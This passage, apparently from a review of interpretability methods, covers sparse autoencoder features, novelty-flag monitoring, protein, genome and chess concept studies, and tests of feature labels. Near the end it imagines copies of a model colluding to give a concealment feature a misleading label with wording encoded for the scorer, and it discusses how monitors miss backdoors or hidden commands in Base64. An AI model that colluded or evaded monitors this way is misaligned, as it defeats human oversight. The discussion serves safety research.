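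Nesting does not guarantee that the first features will be the broad ones. *HiPACE* (2026) includes a theoretical argument about the extreme case in which the smallest dictionary has a single feature. That feature matches the general concept only under an extra assumption, for example about how the data are centred. Even then, the autoencoder uses a narrow feature only if

λ < α²

where λ is the penalty for each additional active feature and α² is the reduction in error that the narrow feature brings. A distinction that barely changes the activations can therefore disappear, however much it would matter to a reviewer.

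Researchers can also train a dictionary specially for rare concepts, an approach Liu and Deng mention in their survey of earlier work. The relation Templeton and colleagues found between frequency and dictionary size gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that anthrax comes up once in a billion tokens of general text, that biology makes up a thousandth of that text, and that all mentions of anthrax are in the biology text. A general dictionary would need about a billion features in use to have an even chance of containing one for anthrax. In the biology text, anthrax comes up once in a million tokens, so a dictionary trained on that text should need only about a million for the same chance.

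This is Bricken's guided search with the subject chosen in advance. It works only if finding a feature depends on how often its concept appears in the autoencoder's training text, which Templeton and colleagues could not establish. If anthrax appeared too rarely in the model's own training data for a distinct feature to form, training a specialised dictionary would not reveal one. The researcher also has to know which field to specialise in, which is easy for anthrax but hard for a pattern nobody has described.

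### Flagging features that are new

Novelty flags are meant for exactly those undescribed patterns. A simple version would work like this:

1. Run the model on a large sample of ordinary text and record which features are ever active. This is the reference data.
2. While the model is in use, compute the same features for each new activation.
3. Raise a flag when a feature is active that was never active in the reference data.
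4. Have a person or another model examine the text that caused the flag.

None of the first three steps requires a label. Bricken told Patel that this is an advantage of dictionaries over linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept, such as deception. A dictionary covers whatever features the autoencoder learned, so nobody has to choose a concept in advance. The idea is part of a wider approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces its output through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal.

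Bricken offered the flag as a suggestion, with no figures for how often it would be wrong. Some of its weaknesses follow from how rare most features are. If a feature is active on a share *p* of tokens and the reference data contain *N* tokens, the chance that it never appears there is roughly

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

A feature that is active on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million. With 100 million tokens, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. These figures assume that tokens are independent. Rare topics tend to be concentrated in a few documents, so the true chances of missing the feature are higher.

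In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly 22 million features were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. Many of these may be useless by-products of training that will never be active. But any that did become active would raise a flag, even though the model had contained them all along, because "first time" in this test only means new to the sample.

Many rare features are also harmless. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of features that seems to reproduce a memorised phrase from software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". They remark that this could be an example of mechanistic anomaly detection, since the model does something special in one narrow case. A monitor whose reference data contained no licences would flag this standard legal disclaimer. They also found a feature that predicts the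 "19" in "COVID-19". A monitor with reference data from before 2020 would presumably have correctly flagged this feature as new, even though it posed no danger.

A novelty flag can also make the opposite, more serious error of missing a dangerous feature because the feature was often active in the reference data. Templeton and colleagues found that some features respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of them. Any large sample of text is likely to include articles about computer security, so these features would already count as familiar when the model began to write vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues also note that a model can represent lying without telling lies. A record of which features have been active before does not distinguish representing a behavior from engaging in it.

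A monitor could instead flag unfamiliar combinations of features, such as a security feature active in the middle of a cooking recipe, but nearly all combinations are unfamiliar. The largest dictionary has about 12 million features in use, which makes some 70 trillion possible pairs. On average, fewer than 300 features are active on a token. Even if every token had 300, a sample of 10 million tokens would contain less than 1% of these pairs. An unseen pair is therefore weak evidence of anything unless the monitor can tell which pairs are surprising.

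New activity can also fall outside the dictionary. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A monitor that tracks only features would miss a change in the unexplained part. A monitor could also flag unusually poor reconstructions, but Leask and colleagues found that reconstruction also gets worse on text involving ordinary concepts that a dictionary lacks, like "make sure".

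The hardest case may be a backdoor, since its effects stay hidden until someone supplies the trigger. Bricken told Patel in 2024 that his team was trying dictionaries on models with backdoors. He thought it would be cheating to set off the behaviour first, and he called it an open question whether a dictionary could reveal a backdoor without that step. The researchers might recognise the backdoor from ordinary text if it used a more general circuit, but they might not if it used a separate trick.

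Bricken also suggested a hypothetical way around the problem, which would flag a feature before its first use. Teaching a model a new behaviour should push its existing features aside to make room. A researcher who had mapped the features before this training could look for a region that the existing features had moved away from and that no input had yet activated, then search for an input that activates it. This requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model for comparison.

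### When a coarse label hides something important

Merging labels is safe if knowing the narrower labels would not change what a reviewer does. For the letters and digits features, it almost certainly would not, because the difference between them comes from the tokenizer and has no bearing on what a string contains. Replacing both with a single label, "Base64", loses a detail that interests only people who study language models.

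Merging A/1/1544 with them is riskier. Suppose a model writes a web page with fifty images stored as Base64, but one of the strings encodes readable commands instead of a picture. A reviewer with a single "Base64" feature would see the same label on all fifty strings, as she would expect. A novelty flag would not help, because both Base64 and Base64-encoded text are common in training data. If A/1/1544 were separate, it would probably be active only on the string with the commands, and she could decode it.

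A cautious reviewer could manage without the separate feature by decoding every Base64 string she found. The coarse label would then be enough, as Bricken suggested, because she would know from it which tool to use. This works because people already know that Base64 can carry text and have a decoder for it. For a pattern that nobody has described, a reviewer would not know what distinctions the coarse label left out or what test to run.

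## The view that specialists can do the reading or be taught to

Brian Chen labelled the Base64 feature because he happened to be on the team that found it. Researchers could also deliberately take features to people who know the subject. If nobody knows the subject yet, somebody might learn it from the model. Some of the best evidence comes from biology and chess, where a generalist could understand little about the features.

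### Matching protein features to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model learns from these strings much as an ordinary language model learns from text. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. This version has six layers of 320 neurons each, and they learned a dictionary of 10,240 features for each layer.

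They did not ask biologists to label these features one at a time. Instead, they compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record what is known about particular stretches of each protein. The comparison had three steps:

1. Take 50,000 proteins and mark every amino acid to which one of 433 Swiss-Prot concepts applies, such as a binding site.
2. Calculate an F1 score for each pairing of a feature with a concept, using half of the proteins.
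3. Count the pair as a match if the score is above 0.5 on that half and again on the other half.

Features were often much narrower than the concepts they were matched to. Feature 7653 is active at two positions in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It was active in every domain tested, but on only 1.1% of the amino acids in them. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. This lets narrow features match a concept, but the resulting label, "tyrosine recombinase", doesn't explain why the feature is active at those two positions in particular.

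In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, covering up to 143 of the 433 concepts. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, covering 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no features matched, so the matches depend on what the model has learned.

Chen had to remember what "ICAg" meant, but here a program could make the connection using a database in which curators had already written down what thousands of protein regions do. The same program can check every feature against every concept, which also avoids most of the labour of reading.

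Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features across ESM-2's layers, and some of those labels are coarse. Three features matched the label for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of bacterial proteins. One was specific to that family, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two responded to barrel shapes more generally but still counted as matches, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611.

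A feature that matches no concept in the database can still have a readable meaning. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a random 1,200 features, and its descriptions predicted how strongly new proteins would activate them, with a median correlation of 0.72. Accuracy hardly depended on how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. But Claude also received database information about each protein, so it drew on the curators' work.

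### When the feature is right and the database is wrong

Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. Feature 939 is active on one amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another database, and found a reference to a Nudix motif. They found a similar gap with feature 436, which responds to part of a family of protein-cutting enzymes.

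These cases show that a feature can correct its reference, but in both, another database already had the answer. A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only one of the proteins Simon and Zou compared had these sites marked, and they inferred the others' sites from it. They say these suggestions need further validation. That requires an experiment, because neither a database nor an expert's memory is enough.

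In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) also trained sparse autoencoders on protein models, and found some features that helped to predict a protein's properties but had no known function. They propose that these features play a role in unknown mechanisms, and offer a visual tool to help people investigate.

### Features of a genome model

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained sparse autoencoders on one of its layers and worked closely with Arc scientists to read the results. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the team found features for a wide range of biological concepts and validated many of these features in a large comparison with established concepts. Arc's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that correspond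 to known concepts in 100 bacterial genomes, ranked by how accurately they identify those concepts.

Mukherjee, in *Contrastive feature search*, describes Evo 2's labelling as "concept-first rather than feature-first". The Evo 2 researchers began with a concept and looked for a matching feature, whereas Bricken and colleagues began with a feature and asked what it meant. Starting with concepts uses a specialist's time efficiently, because she can list the important ones in her field without looking at thousands of meaningless features. But this method cannot find a feature for a concept that is not on her list.

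Even a label with expert support may be unreliable on new data. The team linked feature 19746 to prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. In some it activated cleanly on prophages, but in others it was noisy or activated elsewhere.

The benchmark's main measure is the correlation between predicted and true prophage regions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The feature scored 0.636 on average, and a neural-network classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. That is a good result for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages. It also means "prophage" is only an approximate label for the feature, which would have been hard to discover from the clean examples alone.

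### A case from drug development

A medical example involves nanobodies, small antibody fragments used in drug development. A nanobody that falls apart when warmed is less useful, so researchers want to predict the temperature at which it loses its shape. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) describes a protein model trained to make this prediction and a sparse autoencoder that the researchers used to learn what the model relied on.

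The researchers interpreted the features by hand, using their knowledge of protein chemistry. Some features associated with high stability matched known causes, such as disulfide bonds, which tie parts of a protein together. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had previously described as stabilising, which the researchers call candidates.

Here, specialists looked at a model's features and learned something that might be new to their field, which is close to what Patel doubted anyone could do. The work was slow. The paper says that working out a feature's physical meaning "still heavily relies on manual expert analysis", and suggests that language models could take over some of it.

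### Concepts from AlphaZero

In biology, a specialist usually starts from something her field already knows. A chess study is a better test of the hardest grade of feature, whose pattern nobody has described. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

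A concept in this study is a direction in AlphaZero's activations, as a feature is, but the team did not use a sparse autoencoder. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. The team compared the continuation it preferred with one it rated lower, and looked for a direction that was more active throughout the first:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

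Here *v* is the direction, *z*⁺ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for the other continuation. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping it small leaves most of those numbers at zero, which removes irrelevant information. For plans that work by preventing something, the team reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred continuation with several worse ones, to make it less likely that a direction mixed unrelated ideas.

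To find complex concepts, they used positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. They then filtered the results in two stages.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. For each concept, the team collected positions that illustrated it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. The team trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned much more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

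The second filter tested for novelty. The team recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately, however many they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 concepts.

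### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four players took part, all of whom had held a world championship title. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, thank them by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, the player:

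1. tried to find the best move in four positions
2. studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same four positions
3. tried to find the best move in new positions that illustrated the same concept, usually four

The team never told the players which concept a position illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
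|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Overall, the players' accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

One example of what they had to learn is a puzzle in which the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for this concept, but found two of four afterwards.

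Another concept involved playing for space while a pawn behind. A player found AlphaZero's move in one of the early puzzles but rejected a similar pawn advance after the training. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rank these considerations differently than AlphaZero does, for example by giving more weight to king safety.

### How much the chess study proves

The gains are encouraging but rest on very few puzzles. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if the concepts are treated as independent. The average gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. The concepts are also not fully independent, because each player worked on several.

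The article also describes no control group of players. Without one, it is hard to rule out that the players learned a more general lesson, such as to look for strange moves when the puzzle comes from AlphaZero. The authors raise this possibility, but think that top players look for such moves anyway. They ran a control for this on the student programs, training some on random positions. They could also have tested each player on a concept that only another player had studied. If scores had risen there too, much of the gain would have come from a general lesson.

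The concepts may also be less unfamiliar than they seem. Schut and colleagues say that the one behind the bishop move combines strategies that players already knew from other contexts. It may therefore be closer to a feature that draws on several specialisms than to one that tracks a wholly unknown pattern. The filters also favored less unfamiliar concepts, since they kept only those that a weaker program could learn from examples. Someone reviewing a model for safety could not limit the review to teachable features.

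The study's method also produces no labels, or written descriptions of the concepts, and the authors warn that their own attempts at describing them may not capture them fully. A grandmaster who has learned a concept can use it in a new position, but may be able to teach it only by showing someone else the puzzles. The chess study supports Olah's hope that people could learn a model's unfamiliar abstractions with effort, at least for exceptional players in a game where they can check a plan by playing it out.

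### New words for machine concepts

A concept that people can learn but not describe needs a name. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that researchers coin words for concepts that models use and people lack. Chess players already do something like this with words such as "fork" and "pin", which save them from explaining the whole pattern each time.

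Hewitt and colleagues argue that a good word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. It should also be within reach of what its users already understand. A new word is also less likely to mislead than a familiar one. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar word makes it easy for people to assume that the model's concept is the same as theirs. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out where the two differ.

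Hewitt and colleagues think it would be impractical to rely on ordinary language alone, though they accept the objection that longer descriptions may be able to express any new concept. People could manage without the word "house", but they would have to describe a house every time and could not form words like "houseboat".

They also tested a way to teach a model new words. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers, using examples of preferred responses, until including the word in a prompt had the intended effect. One word controlled the length of responses and another made them more varied.

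Both of these words convey a human idea to the model. Reading rare-knowledge features requires conveying the model's ideas to people. The only word of that kind in the experiments stood for what the model itself treats as a good response. The researchers say that it can help people understand which responses the model favours, but this is a broad notion of quality rather than an obscure technical pattern.

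Hewitt and colleagues also note that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. If Chen's team had found only the rule about every fourth character, a name for it would have made the Base64 feature easier to discuss and to recognise in another model, but no easier to understand.

### Having the model teach its user

The grandmasters learned from fixed examples and could not ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. With a language model, the exchange could take place in words. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a conversation in which the model estimates what its user understands and adapts its explanations accordingly. They hope people could learn superhuman concepts this way and not fall further behind as models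 improve.

For example, a model could explain the COBOL feature to a tax lawyer by starting with the tax rule and introducing only the programming she needs, or do the reverse for a programmer. Neither would have to master the other's profession, and each could ask about anything that seemed wrong.

The proposal depends on a cooperative teacher. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues say that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive people. It gives up some completeness, since the conversation covers what helps the user and may omit other things. It is also hard to test because the user's replies shape the explanation, so two people may receive different lessons. In chess, the team could at least score the result against AlphaZero's moves.

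### Finding the right specialist

Specialists have little time. If 1% of the 12 million features in use in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary needed an expert (an invented figure), and each took ten minutes to label, the work would take 20,000 hours, or ten years for one person working full-time. Teaching people new concepts takes far longer. The chess study needed four of the world's best players to cover 13 concepts.

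Deciding who should see which feature is hardly a problem in the biology studies, because every feature of a protein model concerns proteins. With a general language model, the person sorting the features may not recognise which field a feature belongs to.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a method that could do some of the sorting. To separate the biology features in a Gemma model from the rest, they ran the model on a biology textbook and on history and geology textbooks. They shortlisted features that were active often enough in the biology book, more active there than in the other books, or concentrated in particular chapters.

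For each shortlisted feature, they then assembled a packet with a proposed description and passages from the different books. They kept the feature if the passages supported the description, the concept belonged to biology, and the other books did not fit it equally well. A biologist could use such a packet to label a feature quickly.

Winnicki and colleagues built the method to map what a model knows about a subject, not to assign work to people. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a way of matching features to real specialists. A basic test would be to give the same features to experts chosen by the method and to experts chosen at random, then compare how well each group's labels predict the features' activity on new text.

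Sorting features by textbook would probably work best for those that belong to one well-documented field. Neither a programming textbook nor a tax textbook is likely to contain a program that misapplies a Danish tax rule, so the COBOL feature might not be active in either one, and then it would not be sent to a programmer or a tax specialist.

Simon and Zou put the features of ESM-2 on a public interactive website, and the Arc Institute did the same for Evo models. Biologists can search these sites for features in their own areas, so nobody has to sort the features for them first. This works if a specialist has a reason to look and can recognise what she finds.

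Even perfect sorting by field might not have been enough for A/1/1544, since a team of people who work with computers had seen it before Chen worked it out.

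## Whether a label can be checked by someone who could not have written it

The dispute over whether automated labelling will work is partly about whether checking a label is easier than finding it. If checking is easier, only whoever proposes the label needs the rare knowledge. A reviewer could accept a label from a stranger or an untrusted language model because it passed a test. If checking takes as much knowledge as finding, a reviewer who could not have written the label has no good reason to believe it.

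### Checking the Base64 label with a decoder

The label for feature A/1/1544 is close to the easiest kind to check. It describes the feature as active on Base64 that encodes ASCII text. A reviewer who would never have thought of this can still test it with a Base64 decoder, because the label names the encoding.

The test is reliable because every ASCII byte begins with a 0 bit. Four Base64 characters hold three bytes, and the first bits of those bytes always fall in the same places:

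- the first bit of the first character
- the third bit of the second character
- the fifth bit of the third character

The fourth character can be anything. In random Base64, each of these three bits is 0 half the time, so the probability that a group of four characters decodes to ASCII is

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

For ten groups in a row, a string of 40 characters, it is (1/8)¹⁰, or about 1 in a billion.

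Trying all four starting points, in case the passage begins partway through a group, raises the probability of a chance success to about 1 in 270 million. If she searches a random string of 400 characters for any stretch of 40 that works, she has 361 chances, and the probability rises to about 1 in 3 million. Real files are less random than this calculation assumes. Many contain runs of zero bytes, which Base64 encodes as repeated letter A's and which satisfy the first-bit rule without containing any text. Requiring the decoded characters to be printable excludes these runs.

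The reviewer can use the decoder to find out what one string contains, but the label is a claim about many strings. Suppose the reviewer decodes 1,000 Base64 strings and also runs each string through the model to see whether the feature is active. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodes to ASCII text | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Does not | 30 | 570 | 600 |
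| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of feature-activating strings that fit the label, here 320 of 350, or 91%. Recall is the share of strings fitting the label that activate the feature, here 320 of 400, or 80%. Bricken and colleagues call these specificity and sensitivity.

The vaguer label "Base64" would have 100% precision on these strings, since all of them are Base64, but its recall would be only 350/1,000, or 35%. So a reviewer given this label could tell that it leaves something out, even if she didn't know what.

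These figures depend on which strings she collects. Suppose the feature behaves the same way, but only 50 of the 1,000 strings encode text. The feature would then be active on 40 of those 50 and about 48 of the other 950, so precision would fall to about 46%. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the test set, especially for rare features.

A crude test can also make a good label look bad. Bricken and colleagues built an automatic test for Base64, but its correlation with the main Base64 feature, A/1/2357, was only 0.38. The equivalent tests for Arabic and DNA had correlations of 0.74 and 0.8 with their features. They mostly blame the Base64 test, because it also accepts hexadecimal, a way of writing numbers with the digits and the letters A to F, for which the model has a separate feature. A reviewer who had never heard of hexadecimal might have rejected the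 label "Base64" because of the low correlation. Checking the label therefore takes some knowledge, though less than finding it.

### Wrong labels with high scores

The usual automated score is a weaker check than the decoder. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows how a half-wrong label can pass. It imagines a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score for such a label used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The error affects the score only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the probability of this is

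1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then tested real labels more strictly. They took 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4 labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and use each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those passages fit the label.

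On average, 64% of the text that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the label. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage above.) The F1 score was 0.56. Within this group of high scorers, higher GPT-4 scores did not go with better results (correlation −0.1). One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence.

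These were single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and the test counted any activation above zero. Labels for features should do better. But the scoring method's weakness also applies to features, because random passages rarely include the near misses that a specialised label gets wrong.

Feature labels can fail in the same way. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled. One feature labelled "references to coffee" is active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Another, supposedly about Morocco, is active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". A third, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, is also active on "exposure" in a passage about camera settings.

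Seeing that a coffin is not a coffee takes no specialist knowledge, but someone has to think of trying the word. This part of checking is more like Chen's discovery than like running a decoder, because the tester has to guess what else the feature might be tracking. A reviewer can follow a fairly mechanical procedure to test what a label claims, but no such procedure exists for listing the rival explanations.

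Labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. Ronge and colleagues found five features in a single layer whose labels all mention coffee or cafés. They chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the one about café culture, and measured how strongly every feature responded to every list. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded to its own list more strongly than the other features did. After they adjusted for the features' different scales, the matching feature had the highest total on only two of the five lists. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even when the text described a cup of poison.

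Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems and did not measure how common such problems are. They also found features with accurate labels, including a coffee feature that works in English, German and Japanese. They argue that even a few easily found errors are a concern if people want to rely on labels for safety.

### Features that are inactive on matching text

Low recall can mean that the label is too broad, as with "Base64" for A/1/1544, or that the feature is faulty and misses text it should cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to measure the second problem without using a label at all:

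1. Collect 15 passages that activate the feature.
2. Show them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new passages of the same kind.
3. Run the new passages through the model under study.
4. Record the share that activate the feature, which is its sensitivity.

They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with automated label scores of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. But label scores predicted sensitivity only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24.

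People then compared the new passages with the originals, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitation of the originals.

This human check works for subjects that the raters understand. Most people would see no difference between a Base64 string that encodes a photograph and one that encodes a program. If GPT-4.1-mini had missed the difference too, it might have written strings that encoded nothing readable, and A/1/1544 would have been inactive on them. The feature would then have received a low sensitivity score because it was more precise than the model and the raters judging it.

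The study also leaves out most rare features. Tian and colleagues included a feature only if they found 15 activating passages for it in 2 million tokens and it stayed active when they shortened the passages. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, only 2,061 qualified. Features that require rare knowledge are probably more common among the 79% that did not. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, which is a problem for rare concepts because capturing them requires large dictionaries.

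In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding a machine-written label to the examples in a model's prompt made its new passages less likely to activate the feature. They think this is because such labels are sometimes too general and imprecise.

### High scores for untrained models

A label can be correct without describing anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the finished models and on versions with random weights. One of the random versions, which had learned nothing and could not write a sentence, replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread.

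Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the trained model was given fresh random numbers in place of every token, so that its features had no consistent input to track. Scores then fell nearly to chance, so the scoring method does detect when there is nothing to describe.

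The random models apparently scored well because many of their features respond to a single token. Even random weights turn the same word into the same numbers every time, so a label such as "the word 'nature'" is true and easy to confirm. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but not in those of the random models.

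In 2023, Bricken and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a new dictionary on it. Many of the new features responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores also separated the trained and shuffled models well in that study. The two findings are consistent, because Heap and colleagues also saw a clear gap in their smallest models, and it narrowed as the models grew.

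Bricken and colleagues describe the unreadable features in the shuffled model as active on seemingly arbitrary subsets of familiar contexts, such as computer code. That description would also have fit A/1/1544 before Chen tried the decoder.

Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with a random version of the model, and they warn that a high average score does not prove that the features reflect something learned. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

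### When the explainer and scorer miss the same thing

The scorer's predictions have to match the model's real activations, so a scorer cannot make a false label pass by agreeing with it. A gap in knowledge shared by the explainer and the scorer causes problems when someone chooses the test passages. If neither has learned that Base64 can encode different kinds of data, neither will include a string that encodes a photograph, and the label "Base64" will pass every test they devise.

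The effect on a reviewer's confidence is easy to calculate. Let *w* be the share of labels that are wrong or incomplete, *m* the probability that such a label passes, and *r* the probability that a good label passes. Among the labels that pass, the share of bad ones is

w·m / (w·m + (1 − w)·r)

Suppose 20% of labels are bad and 90% of good ones pass the test (both figures are invented). If the test catches 90% of bad labels, *m* is 0.1, and about 3% of the labels that pass are bad. If the scorer shares the explainer's blind spot and passes 90% of bad labels, *m* is 0.9, and 20% of the labels that pass are bad. That is the same share as before the test, so the reviewer learns nothing from the two models' agreement.

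Kim and colleagues call it self-referential for language models to both write the labels and judge them. Their software, DECODE, uses language models from Meta, OpenAI and Google to write labels, but they warn that these models may agree because they share biases.

Three interpretability researchers used the software to diagnose 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, Kim and colleagues sorted the same features using automated scores alone. In a reference set of 233 features, some were active on unrelated pieces of text. The automated method identified only 10% of these and classified 58% as well explained. The researchers identified 67% to 87%, including many that the automated method had classified as well explained.

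However, each researcher took only about 85 to 105 features through to a final diagnosis, and a simple classifier extended their judgements to the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, each researcher's results across all five categories of diagnosis reached 0.37 to 0.41, barely better than the 0.36 from the scores alone. Combining all three researchers' results raised this to 0.62. The reference answers were also not fully independent of language models, because one of the paper's authors settled them after reading explanations by Claude Opus 4.8.

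People who check the labels can also come to miss what the models missed. One researcher read the machine-written labels before the passages, and later reversed three of the resulting judgements. The other two read the passages first and showed no such bias. All three spent roughly a minute or less on each judgement, and their expertise was in interpretability, not in the subjects of the features. Someone working at this speed would probably not have discovered ASCII text in a Base64 string.

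Collusion between the explainer and scorer would be a worse problem than a gap in knowledge that they share. Suppose both are copies of the model under study, and one of its features is active when it conceals an error. The explainer could label this feature "polite phrasing in emails", using unusual wording from which the scorer could decode what the feature tracks. The scorer would then predict the activations correctly, and the label would earn a high score while misleading human readers. This example is invented, but Kim and colleagues cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels.

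### Independent models, interventions and outside facts

One remedy is to use a scorer from a different developer, which would be less likely to share a motive or a private code with the explainer. Having a third model paraphrase the label first would also help, since a code that depends on particular words would not survive. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so switching developers does less to fill gaps in the scorer's knowledge.

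Causal tests, in which a researcher strengthens a feature or switches it off, avoid part of the problem because the researcher can check the label against the model's behaviour. Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed the supposed coffee feature and asked Llama to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The normal model wrote "coffin", while the altered one used words such as "casket". This confirmed that the model uses the feature and that the label is wrong.

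This worked because they had already noticed the letters "coff" and thought of a funeral. Testing the same feature only on sentences about breakfast would have seemed to confirm the label. A causal test can also make a reasonable label look wrong. When Ronge and colleagues moderately strengthened a feature labelled as being about tennis, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. Tennis appeared only when they doubled the strength.

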